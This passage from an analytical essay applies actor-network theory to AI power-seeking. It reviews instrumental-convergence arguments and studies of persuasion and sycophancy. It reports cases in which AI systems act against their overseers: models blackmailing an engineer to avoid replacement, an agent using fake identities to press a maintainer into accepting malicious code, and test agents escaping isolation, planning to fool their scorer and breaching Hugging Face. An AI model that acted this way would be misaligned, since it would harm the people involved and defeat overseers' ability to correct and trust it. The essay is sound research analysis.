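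We could learn more from a case in which the vendor would lose money by expanding. Suppose the vendor charges a flat fee, and psychiatry's shifts are so complicated that scheduling them would cost more than the fee brought in. The vendor would want to keep psychiatry out and would tell the agent so. An agent that was only the vendor's instrument would leave the department alone. If the agent kept writing to psychiatry's coordinator, the vendor's interests would no longer explain its behavior.

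The vendor could also order the agent to help surgery leave the scheme and build its own roster. The agent might do this as well as it does its other work. If it stalled, or produced a bad roster only for surgery, the cause could be a software fault or a tendency the vendor hadn't chosen. Repeating the test with departments that were joining would help distinguish the two, because an ordinary fault should spoil some of their rosters too.

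Documents could settle some questions that experiments can't. If a product manager's plan from before the contract lists leave approvals as the next thing to sell, the vendor thought of them first. The hospital group is unlikely to see such a plan, but a court or regulator could demand it, along with the agent's instructions and training records.

The documents might also show that nobody planned the expansion, even though the vendor caused it. Perhaps the vendor trained the agent to maximize the number of departments that renewed, and the agent learned to make leaving inconvenient. Lee says the analyst must not decide beforehand which actors, human or not, shape the direction of a collective, and this applies to vendors as much as to machines. The vendor could retrain the agent with a different measure of success and see whether departments found it easier to leave. If they did, the vendor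 could have stopped the expansion all along. If the agent kept finding new ways to retain them after each retraining, the vendor would not control it, despite having built it and still collecting the fees.

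## The view that goals must come first

Suppose the hospital group's scheduling agent keeps finding new ways to hold on to departments, however often the vendor retrains it. A record of its texts and board reports would show how each department came to depend on it, but not why the agent looks for another route whenever somebody blocks one, or whether it would stop at twelve departments. Many people who worry about advanced AI think we can answer those questions only if we know what the agent is trying to achieve. In their view, we can learn how influence spreads by studying networks, but we have to understand actors' goals to predict which one will keep gathering influence when others resist.

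### Different ends, the same means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave instrumental convergence its standard form. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, begins by arguing that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A system could use any amount of this skill to count grains of sand or calculate digits of pi, so we can't infer a system's final goals from its capability.

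Bostrom thinks we can still predict some of an AI system's behavior, because a few means are useful for almost any end. A system that still exists next year can keep working on its goal, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since a later version with different goals would abandon the present ones. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources would help it too. A system that calculates pi has a reason to acquire computers, because more computers produce more digits, and a reason to protect them, because people might switch them off. It needs no love of wealth or fear of death to have these aims. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which most people do without any urge to.

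Bostrom's reasoning resembles that of the St Brieuc biologists, who claimed to know what the fishermen needed whatever their reasons for fishing. Bostrom applies it to the actor who makes the first move. Callon called this actor the *primum movens* and set its reasons aside.

Bostrom's most dramatic prediction, that an AI would expand without limit, concerns a superintelligence with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. He allows that extra resources may not be worth acquiring for a weaker system, and that competition between powerful agents complicates the prediction in ways nobody fully understands.

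Later writers have often kept only part of his thesis. Thorstad separates the claim that certain means would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will therefore pursue those means. He thinks the second is much harder to establish because agents care about several things at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The fear of disempowerment requires an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Thorstad finds no good argument for this claim. His objection is about how far an agent would pursue power, and it leaves open whether we need goals to explain why the agent keeps pursuing it at all.

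### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, Joseph Carlsmith describes three properties a system would need for the danger to be real. It would need advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It would also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Finally, it would have strategic awareness, meaning that this model is good enough to show what it could gain from power over people.

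AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet the planning condition unless it uses such plans to choose its own actions.

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems, and people will have strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use. Some of the systems in use will then seek power on a large scale, causing perhaps more than a trillion dollars of damage. Their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys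 humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six steps hold at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated the argument and added the precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use. Thorstad works from a slightly shorter version that Carlsmith published in 2025, which has the same six steps.

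The report's most persuasive argument here is a comparison with ordinary accidents. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith also imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. People could be badly hurt, but engineers could find the fault and correct it. They would have much more trouble if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted being taken off the grid. On this argument, dependence on a system without a goal is a problem that stays roughly the same while people work on it.

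Carlsmith considers dropping goals from the argument and talking only about systems that cause catastrophes, but one would then need another reason to expect systems to cause them. He thinks instrumental convergence is the best reason available, and that it is strongest if the systems do something like planning in pursuit of objectives.

Carlsmith doesn't require the objectives to be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances, and a planner may consist of many interacting parts that do not plan. An actor-network theorist could therefore call the dangerous system he describes an association and still agree with him about the danger.

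### A formula for being well placed

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They published the final version in 2021. Their agent moves between a limited number of situations, called states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as follows:

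POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and R(s) is the reward for being in it. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. V\*(s) is the largest discounted total the agent could collect from s onward by making the best choices for that reward function. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution, so POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals in general.

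Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The weights on later rewards (γ, γ², γ³ and so on) add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end receives that state's reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so the state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states to stay in, it takes the better one, and the average rises to 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4.

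A fork in a path shows why an agent might move toward such positions. The left branch leads to a single end state, A, while the right branch leads to a hallway with doors to B, C and D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters, so if it wants the highest average reward in the long run, only the rewards of the four end states matter. We draw these rewards independently from one distribution and assume there are no ties. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies on the right for three quarters of reward functions.

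We can reach the same fraction without drawing rewards at random. Four different rewards can be assigned to four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward lands on A in six of them and on one of the three end states on the right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more general results by similarly swapping rewards between states. In their original theorem, at least half of such rearrangements favor keeping more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters for a small environment in which one option is to shut down.

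If A stands for being switched off and the other end states are ways of carrying on, most reward functions favor avoiding A, even though none of them includes a term for survival. In Turner and colleagues' example of Pac-Man, a player who dies is left with one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

### From the fork to trained systems

The theorem is about optimal policies, but for complicated environments engineers have only trained models, which usually fall short of optimal behavior and often have information about only part of their environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their main conclusions to apply to trained models too. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

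Engineers also don't pick reward functions at random. Even if three quarters of all reward functions favored staying on, most of the ones engineers choose might not. Turner and colleagues accept that point too, but add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad raises a further difficulty, which the fork illustrates. Suppose we replace the single switched-off state with five harmless ones, such as five ways of counting sheep. By the same count, five eighths of reward functions then favor going left and staying there. If such counts predict behavior, engineers could make an agent harmless by offering it enough harmless states. But if a sensible agent would regard all five as much the same, the number of states was always a poor guide to what it would do.

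Some evidence comes from an experiment, described by Carlsmith, in which OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nevertheless learned to lock blocks in place and to take the ramps before the seekers could use them. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this, but the game world was very simple and the researchers were not trying to discourage the behavior. They apparently designed the game to see whether the programs would learn to use tools.

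### Where are the pilots?

Turner and colleagues treat power as a property of a position. An agent in the hallway has a POWER of 3/4 even if it never moves. Latour would say that it has no power yet, because nobody has done anything for it.

At the fork, nobody can refuse the agent, and the doors open whenever it chooses. A similar model of a harbor would have an arrow from the harbor master's office to a state called "port closed", and she would have high POWER because many arrows are available to her. But the port closes only if the pilots and everybody else in the chain comply, and the modeler has put all of those people into one arrow, which is a black box in actor-network theory.

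Neither Latour nor Turner makes this comparison, but it suggests how the two accounts could fit together. If the pilots stop obeying, the arrow disappears and the harbor master's POWER falls, so calculating POWER in a real harbor requires knowing what keeps the pilots in their role. Latour's account addresses that question, but it doesn't explain why a harbor master would spend her weekend persuading the pilots to come back.

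### Who mends the alliance?

The St Brieuc biologists' responses to the empty collectors and to the fishermen's raid had little in common except that both would help restock the bay. Someone who knew that restocking was the biologists' steady goal could have predicted that they would try to repair their ties with both the scallops and the fishermen, and that they would care much less about losing an ally who couldn't help with it.

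Goals also explain how one actor can coordinate many others over a long time. Tom West's allies each had their own reasons for helping him, but their work formed one project because West wanted the computer built. An observer who ignored that aim could list the negotiations but would have little idea which would come next.

Actor-network theorists can reply that this view treats the goal as more settled than it is. Latour's man acquires a new aim by picking up the gun, and West accepted a design that some of his best engineers despised. If each ally changes what the actor wants, an observer who explains the sequence by its final aim may be reading a purpose into a series of improvisations. An arrangement can also last without anyone having a steady purpose. Latour's machines hold together because each ally keeps the others in place.

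Bostrom would probably say that West changed only a subgoal. He expects agents to revise subgoals all the time and to protect their final goals. But he also describes cases in which partners affect final goals. An agent that nobody trusts may lose valuable deals, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. A person who decides to have a child may not care much about the child yet, but may expect to come to value it for its own sake. These cases are close to what actor-network theorists describe, though at least the untrusted agent changes its final goals because an earlier goal gives it a reason to.

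The risk argument can survive much of this kind of change. If almost any goal calls for more resources and fewer interruptions, an agent whose goals drift will still want both after each change. Instrumental convergence therefore makes it less important that alliances alter goals. But some alliances might produce a goal that includes stopping. In the hospital example, the emergency department joined only after the agent accepted a limit on who could fill the department's shifts. An agent that came to value such limits for their own sake might then stop looking for more departments. Reasoning about goals in general can't settle whether real systems would do so.

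### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an experiment that bears on this dispute. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and others that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions, told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

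Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the main finding that the model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared its values, and did so more often when they implied that its values were different. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* notes that these scenarios left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Anthropic gave it more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

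Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. According to its summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to engage in blackmail, corporate espionage or similar acts. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and ruled out confusion or error.

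On the strategic reading, the model worked out that it could not pursue its goals after being replaced, and used the affair to stop the engineer. In Callon's terms, which Anthropic doesn't use, the threat is a crude device of interessement, meant to weaken the engineer's ties to his employer's plan. The pleas support this reading, because when the model had gentler means, it used them toward the same end, as a planner that also cared about ethics would. The result also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for good moral reasons. But the models in Anthropic's tests would normally refuse harmful requests too.

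The 84 percent figure fits Bostrom's theory less well than it first seems. He says software agents may care little about preserving a particular copy of themselves, as long as something keeps pursuing their goals. A model that valued its survival only as a means to its goals should therefore have welcomed a more capable successor with the same values, or at least not have risked blackmail to stop it. The blackmail rate did vary in the direction he would predict, but it remained very high. Perhaps the model doubted what the emails said about its successor, or its goals included its own survival. It may also have had no settled goal behind the threat.

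Skeptics favor the last explanation. A language model learns from human writing, which includes many stories about blackmail and about machines that resist being shut down. The testers gave Opus 4 a secret, a deadline and a reminder to think about its goals, and left it only one way to resist. A threat was the obvious way to continue the story, and the model could write it without having a motive. An actor-network theorist might add that the aim came from the combination of the model, the emails and the instructions.

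This reading explains why the behavior depended so much on the setup. But The Next Web (2026) remarks that the harm is the same even if a system was only playing the part of an evil AI. A model with access to email can send the engineer a threat it wrote as part of a story.

The readings differ more in what they predict the model will do over the following week. If the model has a steady goal, it should look for another way to reach that goal when the engineer ignores the threat, and keep looking even after someone changes its instructions. A model that is completing a story should stop trying once it gets a different story. The published rates count threats in separate runs, so they show which means a model chooses in one situation but very little about how an actor would rebuild a broken alliance.

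### After the retraining

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) return to the problem a year later in *Teaching Claude Why*. In a shorter version of the same title, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its agentic misalignment evaluation, meaning that none blackmailed anyone. Opus 4 had done so in up to 96 percent of cases.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic achieved this with new training material in which fictional AI characters who are cornered in similar ways choose differently and explain why. If better stories can remove the behavior, it is more plausible that older stories helped produce it. But supporters of the strategic reading can say the new stories gave the model better goals.

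The training material that Anthropic finally settled on also favors them slightly, because it was less like the test. In it, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or escaping oversight, so the user faced the dilemma, whereas in the blackmail test the model did. The improvement still carried over to the test, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a different response to one scenario. A perfect score could also mean that newer models recognize a well-known test, which Anthropic could check by using unfamiliar situations.

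*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four later failures in advanced models acting on their own: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers. Developers have good reason to worry about all four, but none is obviously an attempt to gain or keep power. A hidden goal might explain any of them. To show that a model had a steady goal, researchers would have to find that model working toward the same end under different instructions and with different allies, and returning to it after someone had undone its work.

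## Evidence on people: persuasion, attachment and refusal

The engineer in Anthropic's blackmail test was fictional, so the test couldn't show whether a real person would have given in. By late 2026 there was better evidence about how people respond. Researchers had measured how far AI systems change people's opinions, charitable donations and willingness to apologize. Thousands of users had campaigned to save a model from retirement, and the maintainer of a software project had refused an AI agent's request. Callon's study suggests asking of each case who defined the problem, who accepted a role in solving it, and how long they kept to that role.

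### More persuasive than debaters, for a while

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants in all. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

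The AI systems' toughest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader group.

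The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and pace, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Like the audience in Brest, they had to take the speaker's word for most of what they heard. The experiment may overstate the gap, though, because it prevented everyone from pasting in text, whereas a professional campaigner working online could have prepared answers ready.

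In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 people rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

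The AI systems did not define the problem in any of these experiments. The debaters picked the proposals, and the researchers assigned the sides and told the models which strategy to use. The participants didn't take on a role that others depended on, and nothing held their new opinions in place once the conversation ended. In Latour's terms, somebody would have had to win their agreement again. An organization with a chatbot could try to do that every week, but Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

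They also point out that companies could tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That would give the companies power even if every campaign could use the same model. This possibility supports the view that companies do the enrolling, though the experiments measured only how well the models argued.

### A chatbot that takes your side

A model can also gain influence by agreeing with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. They gave the models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. The models endorsed the users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models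 sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or critical. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, by 6 to 8 percent on most measures, and were 13 percent more inclined to consult it again. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, half of those who had received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received critical ones.

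This fits Callon's triangle fairly well. The user has a tie to a friend or relative, and the chatbot comes between them. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. Many participants still called the flattering model "objective" or "fair," so they may have felt they had consulted a neutral party.

The experiments can't show how much of the effect came from flattery. They had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the critical model may have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic. The researchers also asked participants whether they would come back, but did not observe whether they did.

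Even so, the 13 percent figure measures one step in the cycle by which a deferential chatbot could seek power, in the *Thesis Eleven* article's sense, which doesn't require the chatbot to have goals. Cheng and colleagues think developers have little incentive to interrupt that cycle, since flattery brings users back.

But flattery is a poor way to steer people, because the people being flattered set the direction, as Data General's customers did for Tom West. The users in the experiment brought their own quarrels and their own view of who was to blame, and the model pushed them further in that direction. A system that kept its users only by agreeing with them might lose them as soon as it asked for something they didn't want to give.

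### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. On August 7, 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, although GPT-5 remained the default. The company later acknowledged that some users needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

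The dispute continued in late September, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on February 13. Four days later it also withdrew the version that outside developers had used to get the latest form of the ChatGPT model.

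Wu (2026) reconstructs these events in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* and analyzes 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Campaigners circulated petitions, organized joint actions and tried to keep the issue in public view. They posted most around the retirement in February.

About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. Of these, 37 percent mentioned trust or an emotional relationship with the model, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of a real substitute. Many posts could count toward two reasons. Demands that OpenAI explain itself or accept responsibility were slightly more common than demands that it keep the model available.

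Users in an earlier sample also had mixed motives. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 of 1,482 posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar. Other users complained that they had spent months building their work around the model and that losing it without notice had hurt their business. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning, and an English speaker who found that the new version sometimes contradicted itself.

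These numbers don't measure what ChatGPT's users as a whole thought. People who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, and the average account in Wu's collection posted about ten times. Wu also worked alone and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. So far, one other person has checked how the reasons were sorted in 200 posts, and similar checks on the demands are still to come.

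### Who recruited the campaigners?

This is the clearest case so far of people acting on behalf of a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that the attachment itself is a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o may have won human allies merely by being pleasant to talk to, whereas the AI systems in Karnofsky's story win them with threats and promises.

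GPT-4o counts as an actant because its manner affected what people did, and GPT-5 did not satisfy them as a replacement. But to have enrolled them, GPT-4o would also have had to give them their cause. The studies of the campaign examined public posts, not private conversations, so they can't show whether the model ever suggested that users defend it. Wu does record one text that GPT-4o wrote about its own retirement, a eulogy that OpenAI requested as part of the GPT-5 launch.

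The company has a stronger claim to have created the attachment. It trained the model, chose how it should talk and kept it as the default for 451 days. An opinion piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, likewise puts OpenAI's product decisions first. But OpenAI wanted its customers to move to GPT-5, and the campaigners refused. The company's plans help explain how people came to rely on GPT-4o, but not why they organized to keep it. This resembles the hospital test in which an agent's behavior diverges from its vendor's interests, except that here the users departed from the vendor's plan.

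The public evidence suggests that users did most of the enrolling. They defined the problem as OpenAI's disregard for the people who depended on its products. They recruited one another, and they spoke for GPT-4o and for users who had never posted anything. Many joined because of the model, and they saw the company as a common opponent. Private conversation logs could change this conclusion. The case for calling GPT-4o the recruiter would be stronger if it had often brought up the idea of campaigning, and if people who had discussed the retirement with it were much more likely to campaign than similar users who hadn't.

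The alliance was strong enough to reverse OpenAI's decision in August but not in February, when the campaigners were posting more than ever. They couldn't keep the model running themselves because it ran on computers OpenAI controlled, which made OpenAI their obligatory passage point. They could have escaped this only if the company had released the model for others to run, and fewer than 1,000 posts asked for that or any other form of long-term preservation. The campaigners could also have threatened to take their money elsewhere, but only about 2 percent of posts were mainly about alternatives. We can't tell from the posts how many subscribers OpenAI expected to lose, or whether it gave way in August for that reason.

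The retirement of GPT-4o is only partly reassuring for people who worry that users will obstruct a shutdown. OpenAI could retire the model because neither it nor its defenders had resources that the company needed badly enough. A hospital or an army that relied on a model would be harder to ignore than an online campaign, even if nobody there felt any affection for the model.

### Posting for a persona

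Some people may have promoted a chatbot as well as defended it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes chatbot "personas," characters that emerge in long conversations and, in Lopez's view, get users to promote them. Users post texts in a persona's name, and other people paste these texts into their own chatbots, where similar characters may then appear. Many of the personas claim to be sentient and talk about spirals, so Lopez calls them Spiral Personas.

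If the description is right, a persona resembles Callon's biologists more than GPT-4o does. It defines the problem as a sentient being in need of help, and it casts the user as its messenger. The role also spreads from user to user without any company having planned it.

The evidence is very weak, however. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez read through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She looked for unusual cases, so her collection can't show how common they are among chatbot users. She saw what users published but not what they had first asked the chatbot to write, and some of them may have been playing a game or writing fiction. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* doesn't independently confirm her findings, because it describes the same search in almost the same words.

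The users' motives also matter. Someone who believes that a persona can suffer may help it much as they would help a stranger in trouble, and may have held that belief before the persona appeared. In that case, the user has taken up a cause and the persona has written some of the text for it. Calling the persona a parasite assumes that it gains at the user's expense, but nobody has measured what either gets from the relationship.

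*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, concedes that the talk of parasites has mostly been descriptive and asks what it predicts. A useful prediction would separate the persona's influence from the user's enthusiasm. Researchers could give volunteers one of two otherwise similar personas, only one of which encourages people to share it, then count how many volunteers share theirs without being paid and how many are still posting three months later. If the two groups behaved alike, the volunteers' own interest would explain most of the spread.

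### A maintainer refuses

In the most direct case, an AI agent picked a particular person and tried to make them useful. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took actions against real people or organizations on the internet without being told to. One agent, which used Anthropic's Mythos 5, took most of the 19 actions as part of a single effort.

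That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code is public. Outsiders can propose changes to such a project, but its maintainers decide which to accept. The agent used fake identities to press one maintainer to approve its code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused real harm.

AISI set the original challenge, but the agent made the maintainer part of it. It treated approval of the code as a step toward its own task and gave the maintainer the role of approver. The fake identities were a device of interessement. They could work only by weakening the maintainer's tie to the ordinary rule against accepting code just because strangers insist on it. That tie held, so the interessement failed. Unlike the biologists at St Brieuc, who offered the fishermen a plausible benefit, the agent had only a deception to offer the maintainer.

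The case gives some support to the view that goals must come first. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it considered continuing under another identity, and AISI attributes its behavior to persistent pursuit of the task. But AISI had given it that goal, and the effort lasted at most a few days. We can't tell from this whether the agent would have pursued the same goal under different instructions.

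The test conditions also made the behavior more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, though agents sometimes behaved this way with correct instructions too. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It planned an outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, but declined an interview with Scientific American, so the public depends largely on AISI's own account.

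We can't infer from one refusal how often maintainers would refuse. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. Latour had the same worry about the porter. A project that relies on one careful maintainer needs that person to be careful every time, while an agent can easily ask again.

### Direction and duration

None of these cases shows that an AI system set a direction and kept people working toward it. The AISI agent chose whom to approach and what it needed from them, but it gained no allies. GPT-4o had allies who stayed loyal for six months, but nobody has shown that it directed them. The experiments on persuasion and flattery measured influence on what people thought, gave and intended, though most of the influence in the persuasion experiment faded.

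*The social consequences of AI delegation* distinguishes asking a chatbot for information from delegating to it, which means acting on its answer in an important decision with little independent checking. Most existing studies record what people intend to do or say they have done. Few observe people relying on an AI system in daily life when something important is at stake.

A study of lasting enrollment would have to follow people for months while a system pursued an aim they had not chosen. It would record whether they kept helping once it required their own time or money, and what the system did when some of them stopped. Such a study would be hard to run ethically, since the researchers would be testing how well a machine can use people. They could make it safer by choosing a harmless aim, such as getting a neighborhood to count birds, and telling participants beforehand that the system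 might try to recruit them.

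## Evidence on machines: agents, software and dependence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, organized themselves and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident accidentally produced material for a study of machines recruiting machines, which would raise fewer ethical problems than a study of machines recruiting people. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, from which outsiders can work out who enrolled whom and how long the alliance lasted. The same questions apply when AI systems gain influence more slowly, as people and firms come to depend on them for their work.

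### A note asking for help

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behavior. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. It also chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

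The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't lead to the flag. Nobody intended this, but it affected which agents joined in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, there are 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

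OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all used the same store of software packages. On July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a note in the store asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part.

The agents soon worked out what the flags were, but thought this wouldn't be enough. From a published paper about the test, they inferred that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer that would work for all of them. In Callon's terms, which METR doesn't use, the scorer became an obligatory passage point for agents with many different tasks.

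As far as METR could tell, though, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed. The agents had built their alliance on a mistaken belief about the scorer. Because they acted on that belief, it held them together just as well as an unanswered question had held together the St Brieuc biologists' alliance.

### Coordinators, recruiters and one refusal

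About ten hours after the first note, an agent arrived with the same task as the note's author and a much larger compute budget. The note's author passed its findings to the new agent, which divided the work into projects and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

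The newcomer also appointed recruiters. They looked for agents that had nearly used up their allowances and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chance of passing. One agent agreed and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and added, "please honor commit". The agent wrote that it would, but METR isn't certain that it did.

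Any agent could also veto a plan or ask the others to hold off. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The first agent dropped the idea.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work but had different leaders. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and the next morning it accessed data it was not authorized to see. After another agent confirmed the result, hundreds abandoned their other projects to join. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part. No single agent led the attack from beginning to end. Several took on the job of coordinating the rest, and the earlier coordinator sent a few assignments but stopped when the attack revealed nothing it could use.

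Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued it anyway. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack. METR found one agent that called the activity malicious and took no part in it. METR found none that alerted a human.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 in helping other agents. The two accounts overlap, since an agent trying to pass could have used either a solution or a way around the scorer.

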